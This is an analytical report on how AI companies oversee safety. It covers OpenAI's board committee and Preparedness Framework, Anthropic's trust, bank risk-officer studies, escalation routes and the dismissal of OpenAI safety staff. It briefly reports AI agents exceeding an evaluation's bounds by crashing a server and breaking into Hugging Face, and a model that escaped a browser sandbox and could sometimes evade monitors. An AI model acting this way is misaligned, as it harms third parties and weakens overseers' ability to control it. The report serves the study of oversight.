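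In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He didn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior and results they can verify.

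The appointment met a deadline in California's memorandum, which gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement "but not the intent", since the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also serve on the company's board. Those nine are supposed to put the mission first in safety decisions, but they are also responsible for a business preparing to sell shares to the public.

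The campaigners also describe financial conflicts. They write that D'Angelo, a member of the committee in 2024, personally holds shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. Such a shareholding is a reason to ask whether a director takes part in decisions that would slow OpenAI's growth, though it doesn't prove that he has made a bad decision on safety.

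The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. There is now some evidence that it has. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were or how long they were delayed.

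In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed OpenAI's compliance with each commitment. The assessment predates Christiano's appointment, which has since settled the last item in this selection.

| Commitment | Assessment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| The SSC has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | The contract isn't public |
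| The chair serves only on the nonprofit's board and can observe the company's meetings | Presumed compliant | Kolter is still chair |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No public sign of staff who oversee the company |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | The deadline was in late October |

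The finding on staff is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI may have given the committee help without announcing it. But testimony in the same trial from Taylor, who chairs both boards, gives it some support. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not and called it a "grantmaking organization". Overseeing the company's tests is different from doing research, but part-time directors with nobody to check a result for them still have to trust the people who produced it.

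OpenAI responded to warning signs before the Hugging Face attack without any known involvement by the SSC. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the company's agents to an evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7, and the agents later broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

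This problem involved models OpenAI had not released, but the committee's best-documented interventions concern releases. California's memorandum also covers development, so the committee could probably have demanded changes to the evaluation in June if it had known enough to ask for them.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives outsiders power over who sits on its board. According to the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that the number would grow in stages. By late 2026 it had reached four of the seven directors.

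loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed the directors as of October 7. Common shareholders had elected chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty.

The empty seat mattered because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the other three didn't, he would decide. The trust could prevent this by filling the seat.

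According to Anthropic's registration statement, once the company sells shares to the public, the co-founders' special share will also carry a majority of the votes for the directors whom the trust doesn't elect. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

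Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German, says the trust can stop company decisions but calls it opaque. The clearest public example is the rule in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that certain decisions about a model's risks need explicit approval from both the board and the trust.

In other cases, the board and the trust learn of the decision only afterward, which is similar to directors receiving papers from management. The trust can also request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, according to thesythesis.ai's *The Filing*, but a blog post is a weak source for such an important right. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public and may give the trustees other rights to information.

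No safety executive is publicly known to report to the board or the trust, and the policy gives neither body a role in appointing or removing the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). If the RSO and Dario Amodei disagreed about a model, the RSO could presumably approach a director the trust had elected. But the policy does not require the director to hear the RSO in private, and it does not protect the RSO afterward.

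OpenAI's SSC can halt a release itself, while Anthropic's trustees usually have to work through the directors they elect. If those directors had a majority, they could replace the chief executive. That is a larger power than halting a release, but it would be poorly suited to getting three more weeks of testing.

### Whether directors can do the job

Directors meet too rarely to follow a company that releases models quickly. If Dunmore released a model every month and its committee met every quarter, at least eight of the year's 12 releases would come in months without a meeting. The obvious solution is for the committee to review each model when it is ready. OpenAI seems to do this to some extent, since Kolter spoke of a "final review" before release. But a review at that point is too late to catch a danger that arises during training. A committee also needs a rule that the company must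 tell the chair about certain events, such as an agent escaping its test environment, within a day.

Many directors also lack the technical knowledge to question what they hear. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan comes from the drug industry and Liddell from corporate finance. They may be good at noticing an evasive answer, but they are less likely to notice that a test was too easy. OpenAI has partly solved this problem by putting Kolter and Christiano on the SSC. When it appointed Kolter, OpenAI (2024) said his work focused mainly on AI safety, alignment and the robustness of machine learning systems. Having a second expert gives the other members a chance to hear the experts disagree, when they might simply follow a single one.

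The most serious objection is that directors depend on management for information, and expertise doesn't help much with that. Even Christiano can't question a result he never sees. The best remedy is a small staff who work for the committee and can read test results without asking an executive. At Dunmore, two analysts could look through the 300 tasks and find the seven missing logs themselves. They would need guaranteed jobs afterward, or careers outside the research division, to be free of its influence. California's memorandum provides a legal basis for such a staff at OpenAI, but only through its general promise of resources to the nonprofit.

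Private sessions are much easier to arrange. They work best as a fixed item at every meeting, because a safety head's request for one signals that something is wrong. OpenAI's 2024 promise of "regular engagement" comes closest to providing for them, but it would also allow meetings with the safety head's superiors present. The memorandum's guarantee of access to the company's employees doesn't ensure private sessions either.

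Contact with directors isn't enough to protect an employee. According to the letter that Korbak and colleagues sent to the SSC after their dismissal, Mikita Balesni had done his work with other companies "in coordination and discussion with board members" as well as senior executives. OpenAI dismissed him anyway. The letter doesn't say whether those directors knew of the decision in advance. A functional reporting line would have required the company to ask them, but only if it covered his post, and such lines usually cover only the head of a team.

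Directors can also lose their posts. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but within five days he was on his way back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The present structure offers more protection. As Not For Private Gain explained in 2025, shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. They can't remove Kolter or Christiano this way, because neither serves on the company's board.

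The nonprofit's other directors may be a greater threat to the committee's independence. The SSC is a committee of their board, so they can presumably change its members. California's memorandum requires OpenAI to tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but it doesn't mention changes to its members. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favor growth, because it will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this might bias the committee's decisions on releases.

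Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, but a trustee who wants another term after the first year needs the other trustees' support. loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that would let other shareholders override the trust, but presumed that the unpublished trust agreement lets a large majority of those shareholders dissolve it. If so, the trust's protection for safety depends partly on a voting threshold that the public doesn't know.

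## What studies of risk, compliance and security officers found

Most arguments about who a safety head should report to rest on reasoning about incentives, but banks offer some evidence. Many have had a chief risk officer (CRO) for decades, and their share prices reflect losses daily. A CRO monitors the risks that lenders, traders and executives take, often in pursuit of bonuses, so the job resembles a safety head's job of judging other people's models. Economists have compared banks whose CROs differed in rank, pay and whom they reported to.

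Banks with powerful chief risk officers (CROs) generally did better in the financial crisis of 2007–2008 than other banks. But the main comparison of reporting lines depends on just 13 banks. Researchers also found no sign that a law forcing banks to appoint CROs and set up risk committees made them safer.

### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied how American banks performed between July 2007 and December 2008. They used the banks' 2006 filings to see how each had organized its risk management before the crisis. Their detailed data, including the reporting line of the chief risk officer (CRO), covered 85 fairly large banks. The CRO reported to the board in seven of them and to the chief executive in six.

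The table compares each group with the rest of the 85, after adjusting for size, capital, lending, earlier stock returns and other differences. The ranges in the second row are calculated from the t-statistics that Aebi and colleagues published.

| Difference from other banks, in percentage points | CRO reported to the board | CRO reported to the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Stock return during the crisis | 24 higher | 28 lower |
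| Approximate 95% range for that estimate | 7 to 41 higher | 0 to 55 lower |
| Stock return, also allowing for the bank's performance in a 1998 crisis | 29 higher | 32 lower |
| Net income for 2007 and 2008 as a share of equity | 9.5 higher | 16.6 lower |

These differences seem too large for the reporting line alone to explain. The average bank among the 85 lost 26% of its stock market value. If a bank with neither reporting line had lost that much, the estimates imply that a similar bank would have lost 2% if its CRO reported to the board and 54% if its CRO reported to the chief executive. With only six or seven banks in a group, one bank's collapse or good luck can change the average a lot.

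The other banks are also an odd benchmark. Before the crisis, most banks had no CRO, only a head of risk who usually reported to the chief financial officer. Taken literally, the results would mean that this arrangement was better for a bank than having a CRO who reported to the chief executive. It is at least as likely that the six banks ran riskier businesses and, for that reason, had a CRO report to the chief executive.

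Rank alone did not seem to help. Banks whose CRO belonged to the top executive team had no better stock returns than the others. Banks with a board risk committee had returns 31 percentage points lower, but each meeting the committee held during the year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. By these estimates, banks with a committee did better than those without one only if it met more than six times a year. The average committee met four times, as often as Dunmore's does.

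Aebi and colleagues concluded that the chief risk officer (CRO) and the chief executive should rank equally and ideally both report to the board. They accepted that this might reduce a bank's performance in normal times. A CRO who restrained lending in 2006 would have made her bank look worse than its rivals before anyone could have known she was right.

Lone found a similar pattern among female CROs in a thesis on risk-taking by banks. Banks took less risk if these women reported to the board instead of the chief executive, but appointing a woman alone was not enough. The finding doesn't establish whether the reporting line matters as much for men.

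### How careful companies distort the comparison

The same managers choose a bank's reporting lines and how much risk it takes. Suppose there are 100 banks, half of them cautious and half bold. In a crisis, every cautious bank loses 10% of its value and every bold one loses 30%, whoever its CRO reports to. If the CRO reports to the board at 40 of the cautious banks but only 10 of the bold ones, then even though the reporting line has no effect, banks with a line to the board will lose 14% on average and the others 26%.

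This is called selection, and it makes a strong reporting line look more useful than it is. Reverse causation can have the opposite effect. If banks give their CRO a line to the board after a disaster, banks with that line will have worse records than banks without it, so a useful reform may look harmful. A bank may also appoint a strong CRO because it is about to enter a dangerous business.

Aebi and colleagues dealt with part of the problem. They recorded each bank's structure in 2006, so losses in the crisis can't have caused it. Their results also held when they accounted for how each bank had fared in the 1998 crisis, a rough measure of how much risk it had taken. But they could not rule out hidden differences between the banks. That would have required a statistical instrument, something that affects a bank's losses only by changing its reporting line, and they wrote that no valid one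 existed.

### Measuring a risk officer's power

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, had more data and better ways of handling selection, but did not study reporting lines. They built a six-part index of how strong and independent risk management was at 72 large American bank holding companies from 1994 to 2009. Together, these companies owned 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

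| Part of the index | Average across banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a CRO or an equivalent | 81% |
| The CRO is an executive officer | 40% |
| The CRO is among the five best-paid executives | 21% |
| The CRO's pay, without stock and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| At least one independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 31% |
| The risk committee meets more often than the average one | 44% |

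A bank that does well on one part tends to do well on the others. Ellul and Yerramilli used principal component analysis to combine the six parts into the single score that best captures what they have in common, so they did not have to decide how much each part should count. The pay figure is partly a guess, because companies disclose the pay of only their top five executives. If the CRO was not one of them, the researchers assumed that she earned slightly less than the lowest-paid of the five.

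The main measure was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's stock over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large change, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower. For the average bank, that would reduce the loss from 4.7% to 4.1%. This estimate compares each bank with itself over time, so a permanently cautious culture can't explain it. A simpler comparison between banks gave a reduction of about 5%.

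Banks with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. It is less clear how their risk officers achieved this. The high scorers seemed to have held fewer of the mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the very large holdings of the biggest banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli also tested whether banks strengthened their controls after a failure. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian crisis raised their scores no faster than other banks in the following years, and their scores remained lower until 2009. This makes reverse causation less of a concern, but it also suggests that some banks combined high risk with weak controls for a decade, which makes selection a greater concern.

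To address selection, Ellul and Yerramilli used an instrument, predicting each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own culture can't have caused its peers' reforms, and the predicted scores were still associated with lower risk. But the method fails if the peers' reforms are connected with the bank's later risk other than through the bank's own controls. A 1999 law let banks into new kinds of business, and banks of similar size may well have entered the same ones. Ellul and Yerramilli believed that strong controls reduce risk and that changes in a bank's attitude to risk affect both its controls and its risk, but they thought the two effects were very hard to separate.

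It's also unclear from the index which part a company should copy. When the researchers looked separately at the CRO's pay and the quality of the board's oversight, neither was significantly linked to tail risk within the same bank over time. A company therefore can't count on getting the benefits of a high score just by giving its risk officer a raise. The researchers also cite work on mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, who found fewer defaults where the risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay.

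### When a law required risk officers

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, reduced the selection problem by studying banks that were legally required to have risk oversight functions. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules under it required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a CRO who reported directly to both the chief executive and the committee.

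Many of the banks already complied with the law, so the researchers compared them with the banks that had to change. Suppose risk fell by 30% at banks that had to set up a committee and by 20% at banks that already had one. The researchers would attribute only the extra 10 percentage points to the law, because the end of the crisis and other changes should have affected both groups equally.

The data covered 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. The main measure of risk was how much a bank's stock price moved from day to day. Fourteen banks had to set up a committee, and this had no detectable effect. The researchers also compared banks slightly above the $10 billion threshold with banks slightly below it, which should otherwise be similar, and again found no detectable effect.

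Only four banks newly had to appoint a CRO. Their risk rose relative to the comparison group by 23% of the typical bank's risk, but the effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Banks that already had a CRO or a committee had become especially volatile during the crisis, so their risk had more room to fall afterward. This is a plausible explanation for the result, since the four banks' relative risk would have risen even if their new CROs had changed nothing.

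The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), reached the same conclusion. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes 120 versions of the analysis, with data extended to 2018. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14%, and did not change significantly in 83%. Chance alone would produce a few percent of significant results in each direction. The versions also reuse much of the same data, so they provide far less evidence than 120 separate studies would.

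Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested only whether a bank had a CRO, because they could not tell from public filings whether the CRO really reported to the people the law named. These results therefore don't show that reporting lines are useless. The researchers suggest that some banks may have appointed a CRO without giving her any power, and that others may have found that they had been taking too little risk and increased it.

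The null result is therefore compatible with the findings of Ellul and Yerramilli. By their broad definition, every bank in the sample had a CRO by 2008, but the crisis still happened. The differences they found were between banks where the CRO had high rank, high pay and an active committee above her, and banks where she did not. It is fairly easy for a law to require banks to have a CRO, but much harder for it to require that colleagues take her seriously.

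Appointing a risk officer may even increase risk-taking. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that banks expanded their use of new and untested derivatives after appointing chief risk officers (CROs). One explanation is that the CROs wanted the best return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives seemed to offer it. The other is moral licensing, in which people feel free to be less careful because they have already done something responsible. At an AI company, a product manager might relax about a launch because 40 colleagues work on safety. The study tested the effect of appointing a CRO, not of whom the CRO reported to, so it doesn't show whether reporting to the board would make either problem better or worse.

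### Internal auditors and the audit committee

The IIA's standards call for a functional reporting line to the board, usually through its audit committee, but the evidence for this is less definite than the standards. Norman, Rose and Rose tested that kind of arrangement in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (2010) and noted that nobody had "validated or systematically investigated" its supposed benefits.

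In one experiment, 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud under different reporting lines. The researchers decided who reported to whom, which avoids the selection problem that arises when cautious and reckless companies choose their own reporting lines.

Auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk of fraud to the audit committee than when they reported it to management, and they gave the committee lower assessments of the risk. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the standards. A plausible reason is that a warning to directors has larger consequences. A manager can look into it quietly, but directors may demand an explanation from executives, who will know which auditor gave the warning.

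The experiment measured what auditors wrote in an exercise, not how much fraud a company caught. An auditor who has met the same directors every quarter for five years may be less afraid of them. Even so, the result suggests that a safety head may not speak freely as soon as she has access to the board. At Dunmore, she might call a risk "serious" in the research chief's office, then describe it as "moderate" the next day to three directors she hardly knows.

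### Compliance and security officers

Compliance officers often report to the general counsel, and chief information security officers often report to the executive in charge of technology. An AI safety head is in a similar position if she reports to someone with a stake in her findings. A compliance officer may uncover a violation that the general counsel would prefer to keep confidential, and a security chief may want to delay a system that the technology executive has promised to deliver. The case for changing either reporting line is based far more on arguments like these than on measured results. The bank studies don't provide those results because they don't cover either job.

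The effect of the reporting line is hard to measure partly because an independent officer finds more problems. Suppose hackers break into each of two companies 20 times a year. At the first, the security chief reports to the technology chief and detects five of the intrusions. At the second, the security chief reports to the chief executive, has a larger monitoring budget and detects 15. Judged by the official records, the second company would seem three times as easy to attack.

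The number of compliance violations is also a flawed measure because it depends on the officer's own vigilance. A better study would use outcomes that don't, such as how often hired testers get into the company's systems, or how many violations regulators discover before the company does. It would also need data on when and why each company chose its reporting line, since many will have changed who their security chief reports to after a serious breach.

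The same caution applies to published tests of AI models. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 showed more worrying behavior than earlier models, which could reflect a worse model, better tests or more honest reporting. A company with a weak safety team might have found nothing to disclose.

### What carries over to AI companies

The bank research gives a director good reason to consider more than a safety head's title. Most parts of Ellul and Yerramilli's index have obvious equivalents at an AI company. A director can ask whether the safety head is an executive, how her pay compares with the chief executive's, whether anyone on the board's safety committee has relevant experience, and how often the committee meets. OpenAI would get a mixed result, since there are two managers between its safety head and Sam Altman, but the SSC includes two experts on AI safety. Anthropic would do well on rank if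 a co-founder is still its Responsible Scaling Officer.

Nobody can yet check whether a high score would make an AI company safer. Researchers can judge banks by daily stock prices and regular figures for bad loans, but the worst AI accidents would be rare and might have no precedent. If a severe incident happened at 10% of AI companies each year under one reporting line and at 5% under another, a study would need about 435 company-years of data for each line to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. The twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI scored would take more than 70 years to provide enough data for both lines.

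Bank studies also mostly measure losses to shareholders. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and in some estimates did worse. They suspected that boards had pushed banks to maximize shareholders' wealth, which meant taking more risk. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in its developer. A reporting line to the board protects those people only if the directors have a duty or a desire to consider them.

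A bank's CRO also has advantages that a safety head lacks. She can compare this year's defaults with decades of earlier ones, and government examiners may ask why the bank ignored her. Her models can still be badly wrong, as the crisis showed, but her colleagues agree on what a loss is. A safety head who finds that a model behaves differently when it appears to detect a test may first have to persuade her superior that the finding matters. Because AI companies have few settled rules for when to stop, her superior can also overrule her more easily.

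Chief risk officers differ from alignment researchers most in the work they do. A chief risk officer doesn't write the loans she monitors, so a bank loses little when it moves her away from the lending department. Alignment researchers help make the models, so a similar move would make them more independent but somewhat less useful. The bank evidence is therefore most relevant to dangerous-capability testers and to officers who approve releases.

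## Setting the route by which a concern moves upward

If a concern can go only up the reporting line, any manager along the way can stop it. A company can reduce this risk by adopting a separate written escalation route that sets out who must be told of a problem, how soon, and who then decides. Such a route can work with any reporting line.

Suppose that eleven days before a launch, one of Dunmore's testers notices that the new model looked for passwords in 3 of 400 tasks that didn't need any. Dunmore has grown, and there are now four managers between the tester and the chief executive: her group leader, the head of testing, the safety head and the research chief.

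### What a written route has to settle

Dunmore must first decide what triggers escalation. If its rule covers "serious" findings, the tester has to judge whether three searches in 400 tasks are serious, and her group leader can disagree. Listing events in advance is safer, such as any attempt by a model to get access its task doesn't require. Reporting one is then routine and doesn't imply that a colleague has been careless. At OpenAI, such a list could have brought the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack to someone more senior. But a list can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, so staff also need the right to escalate anything else that worries them. The list should also be short, because managers will soon stop reading alerts that arrive forty times a week.

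The next choice is who must receive the finding. The tester could send it to the safety head, the head of security and the chair of the board's safety committee at the same time, so no single manager could hold it back. However, each recipient may assume another is dealing with it, so the rule should make one of them responsible for replying.

Missing a deadline should have a consequence. Dunmore might give the tester 24 hours to report the searches and the safety head three days to reply. Holding the launch until someone replies would give a busy executive a reason to read the concern, which he could otherwise dispose of by ignoring it.

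Dunmore could also let the safety head pause a launch for five days on her own authority, and let only the chief executive end the pause early, in writing. The time limit limits the delay if she is wrong, and the written requirement prevents him from overruling her simply by not responding.

The record of the decision should include the tester's own description of the searches, the names of anyone who disagreed with the outcome, and the decision-maker's reasons, so that a director who reads it will know about any disagreement. Settling the wording early also helps, because the auditors in Norman and colleagues' experiment gave the audit committee milder assessments than they gave management. Dunmore's lawyers may object, correctly, that a court could demand the record, but it would also protect an executive who had overruled the tester for good reasons.

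The last choice is where the tester can go if a superior is the problem. If the research chief tells her group to stop testing so that he can keep the launch date, she needs a route to someone whose job doesn't depend on him, such as the committee's chair. California's law gives safety staff at the largest developers an anonymous channel, but a report made through it might not reach the directors for three months.

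### A test result's path through OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a route for test results on three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework on legal compliance, it still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest public one.

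If a new model exceeds a preset score on OpenAI's automated hacking tests, the evaluators' results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), along with anything that might affect their interpretation. The evaluators don't have to convince a manager that the score is worth reporting, because every model the framework covers goes through these tests before release.

The SAG then decides whether the model has really reached one of OpenAI's two dangerous levels, and can first ask for deeper tests, such as attacks by human experts. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs them during development as well. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers the planned protections, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.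 After reading it, the SAG can ask for more evidence or recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review that decision and demand information about it, and the board can reverse it.

| Stage | Who can set aside the advice from below | Who learns of it |
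|---|---|---|
| The evaluators' results reach the SAG | The SAG, if it judges that the model hasn't reached the level | OpenAI records the SAG's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary |
| The SAG's members disagree | The SAG's chair, who makes its final decisions | The same record, but with no explicit duty to include the members' dissent |
| The SAG's recommendation reaches the leadership | The chief executive or his designee | No explicit duty to tell the SAG, the staff or the SSC why |
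| The SSC reviews the decision | The board | No explicit duty to tell the staff |

The third stage is the weakest. The leadership can reject the SAG's advice or decide without its participation. OpenAI explains that the group can't "filibuster", or block a decision by withholding its advice. This rule has a sensible purpose, since a divided committee could otherwise delay an urgent repair, but it isn't limited to emergencies.

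The leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. A member who repeatedly recommends delay may worry about being reappointed. The framework doesn't name the members. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had led the group for two months, but OpenAI expected the chair to rotate.

The word "designated" matters to directors because if Sam Altman designated Mark Chen, the research chief would decide whether to accept advice about models his own organization had built. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether Altman has designated anyone.

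The SAG must also try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Its members therefore consider how much a recommendation would disrupt the launch before they make it, and the leadership can then weigh the same disruption again. A director who wants to know how worried the evaluators were should ask for the Capabilities Report as well as the recommendation.

An employee can sometimes discover that OpenAI's leadership rejected the SAG's advice. She can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, then compare it with what OpenAI released. This right is useful, but she has to think to ask, and OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information. If she suspects a violation of the framework, she can report it under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate.

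No step has a deadline in hours or days, though the SAG can fast-track a report if a severe risk develops quickly. This may do little harm for a planned release, because OpenAI has promised not to release a dangerous model until its safeguards are good enough. The lack of deadlines is more serious if the model is already running inside the company.

### The first Critical model

The framework's hardest known case came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, which it did in hacking. In one test, it found and used two previously unknown software flaws. In another, it built an attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

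The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on August 28. It then judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model on September 3.

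OpenAI published a good deal of evidence for that judgment but didn't explain who had made it. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions the SAG. The group may have recommended release, or the leadership may have gone further than the group advised. The difference matters because some of the findings were open to argument. Astra respected limits better than its predecessor, but its written reasoning was harder to monitor, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. A record of dissent would show whether the people who study monitoring thought the model was ready.

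OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it. The company needed this earlier trigger because the attack on Hugging Face began during internal testing. A bad result can also stop a launch. About a month after Astra's release, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had failed the company's safety tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

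### How Anthropic's staff report a breach

Anthropic's best-known procedure starts when someone suspects the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, whereas OpenAI's route starts from a test result. *Voluntary commitments* describes Anthropic's procedure along with the company's two other channels, an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

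An Anthropic employee can report a suspected breach anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. According to AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), or to Anthropic's president if it concerns the RSO. Board members can also use the channel, and the policy seems to cover research partners and organizations that evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic posted an updated policy in March 2026, so the recipients may have changed since AIWI described them.

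This procedure improves on OpenAI's framework in one respect, by naming a second recipient for cases in which the first is the problem. But the second recipient isn't very independent of the first. An employee who thought that the chief executive and the RSO had broken the policy in a joint decision would report it to the president, who is the chief executive's sister. The president might investigate fairly, but an employee who doubted that would need a named director outside management to report to, preferably one elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

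A channel for reporting policy breaches also leaves out some safety concerns. Suppose Anthropic's leaders accept an argument for a model's safety that one of their researchers considers weak. The policy leaves that judgment to them, so she probably has no breach to report. She can criticize the draft Risk Report or use the general forum, but no one senior has to answer her in either case. Anonymity may not protect her much if only five people understand the test she is writing about.

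### What a second route is worth

A rough calculation shows how much a second route could help Dunmore's tester. If each of her four managers passes on a concern with probability 0.8, it reaches the chief executive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. Even with four fairly conscientious managers, the concern will more likely than not fail to reach the chief executive.

Suppose she can also write to the board's safety committee, and this works half the time, whatever the managers do. Her concern fails to reach anyone with authority only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.30. The chance that it gets through therefore rises to about 0.70.

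| Arrangement at Dunmore | Chance that the concern gets through |
|---|---|
| Four managers | 0.41 |
| Two managers | 0.64 |
| Four managers, each of whom passes on 90% of concerns | 0.66 |
| Four managers and an independent second route | 0.70 |
| The same, but the research chief can block both routes | 0.65 |

An unreliable second route therefore helps more than removing two managers. The gain is smaller in the last row because the two routes tend to fail together. This could happen if the research chief must approve everything his staff send to the committee. The example assumes that he still lets 80% of concerns through and that the second route still works half the time overall. Any concern he blocks fails on both routes, so adding more routes that he controls could never raise the chance of a concern getting through above 0.80.

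The small fall from 0.70 to 0.65 applies to ordinary concerns. Independence matters most when a concern is about the research chief's own conduct, which is the kind of case for which a company needs a second route. Suppose he would let such a concern through only 20% of the time. The main route then works with probability 0.10. Adding a second route that he can block raises the probability to just 0.16, while adding an independent one raises it to 0.55.

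The probabilities are invented, and real managers influence one another. If the first three treat a concern as urgent, the fourth will probably find it harder to drop. Still, the calculation is a reason to ask who at any given company could stop a concern on every route. At OpenAI, test results can go to the SAG without passing through the managers above the evaluators, but the leadership appoints the SAG and decides what to do with its advice. Only the SSC and the rest of the board are beyond the leadership's authority.

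### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety and alignment staff. A week later the three published a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, which they considered responsible for overseeing safety at the company. The table combines the letter with the three employees' posts on X, quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

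| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He consulted his reporting line throughout, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
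| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported her mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message |

OpenAI replied that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that the violations happened more than once and went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor models and support open discussion with other safety researchers. Forlini noted that OpenAI didn't disclose the specific violations.

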